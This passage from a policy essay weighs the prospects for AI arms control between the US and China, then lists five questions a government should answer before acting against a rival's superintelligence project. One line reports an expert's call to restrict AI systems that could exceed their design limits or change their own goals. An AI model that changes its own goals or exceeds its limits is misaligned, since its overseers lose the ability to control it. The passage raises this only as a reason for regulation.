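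Political support is also uncertain. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In China, several leading experts have rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, as saying that development matters above all else (*Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*).

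The same experts favour some kinds of cooperation. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants mandatory incident reporting, as in civil aviation. A narrow deal on these points looks more likely than a general slowdown. The opposition might also weaken in an emergency, as Khrushchev's did in October 1962.

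### Questions before the first step

A government that is considering any of these measures should have written answers to five questions.

1. What will the measure stop, and by when? The answer should give the expected delay in weeks and the date after which the measure would no longer be worth taking. In the supply example that date comes within about two months.
2. What will it leave in place? A chip cut leaves the installed machines, any trained models and the people who know how to build more. If those are enough to finish the project, the measure needs a demand attached to it.
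3. What may the rival have that nobody has found? It could have a second data centre, copies of a model or a more efficient method. It could also have access to the government's own networks, ready for use in reply. The government should prefer a first step that would not be disastrous if any of these turned out to exist.
4. What comes next, and will the first step make it harder? A public supply cut warns the rival to hide and protect its machines, much as Kennedy's speech prompted Soviet crews to cover theirs. The government should decide beforehand what evidence would lead it to the next step and who would make the decision.
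5. What will the rival get if it complies? Beijing would probably ask for relief from export controls and for matching limits on American companies. Washington has so far kept the controls out of its AI talks with China, so its negotiators would need to know before a crisis whether they could offer either.
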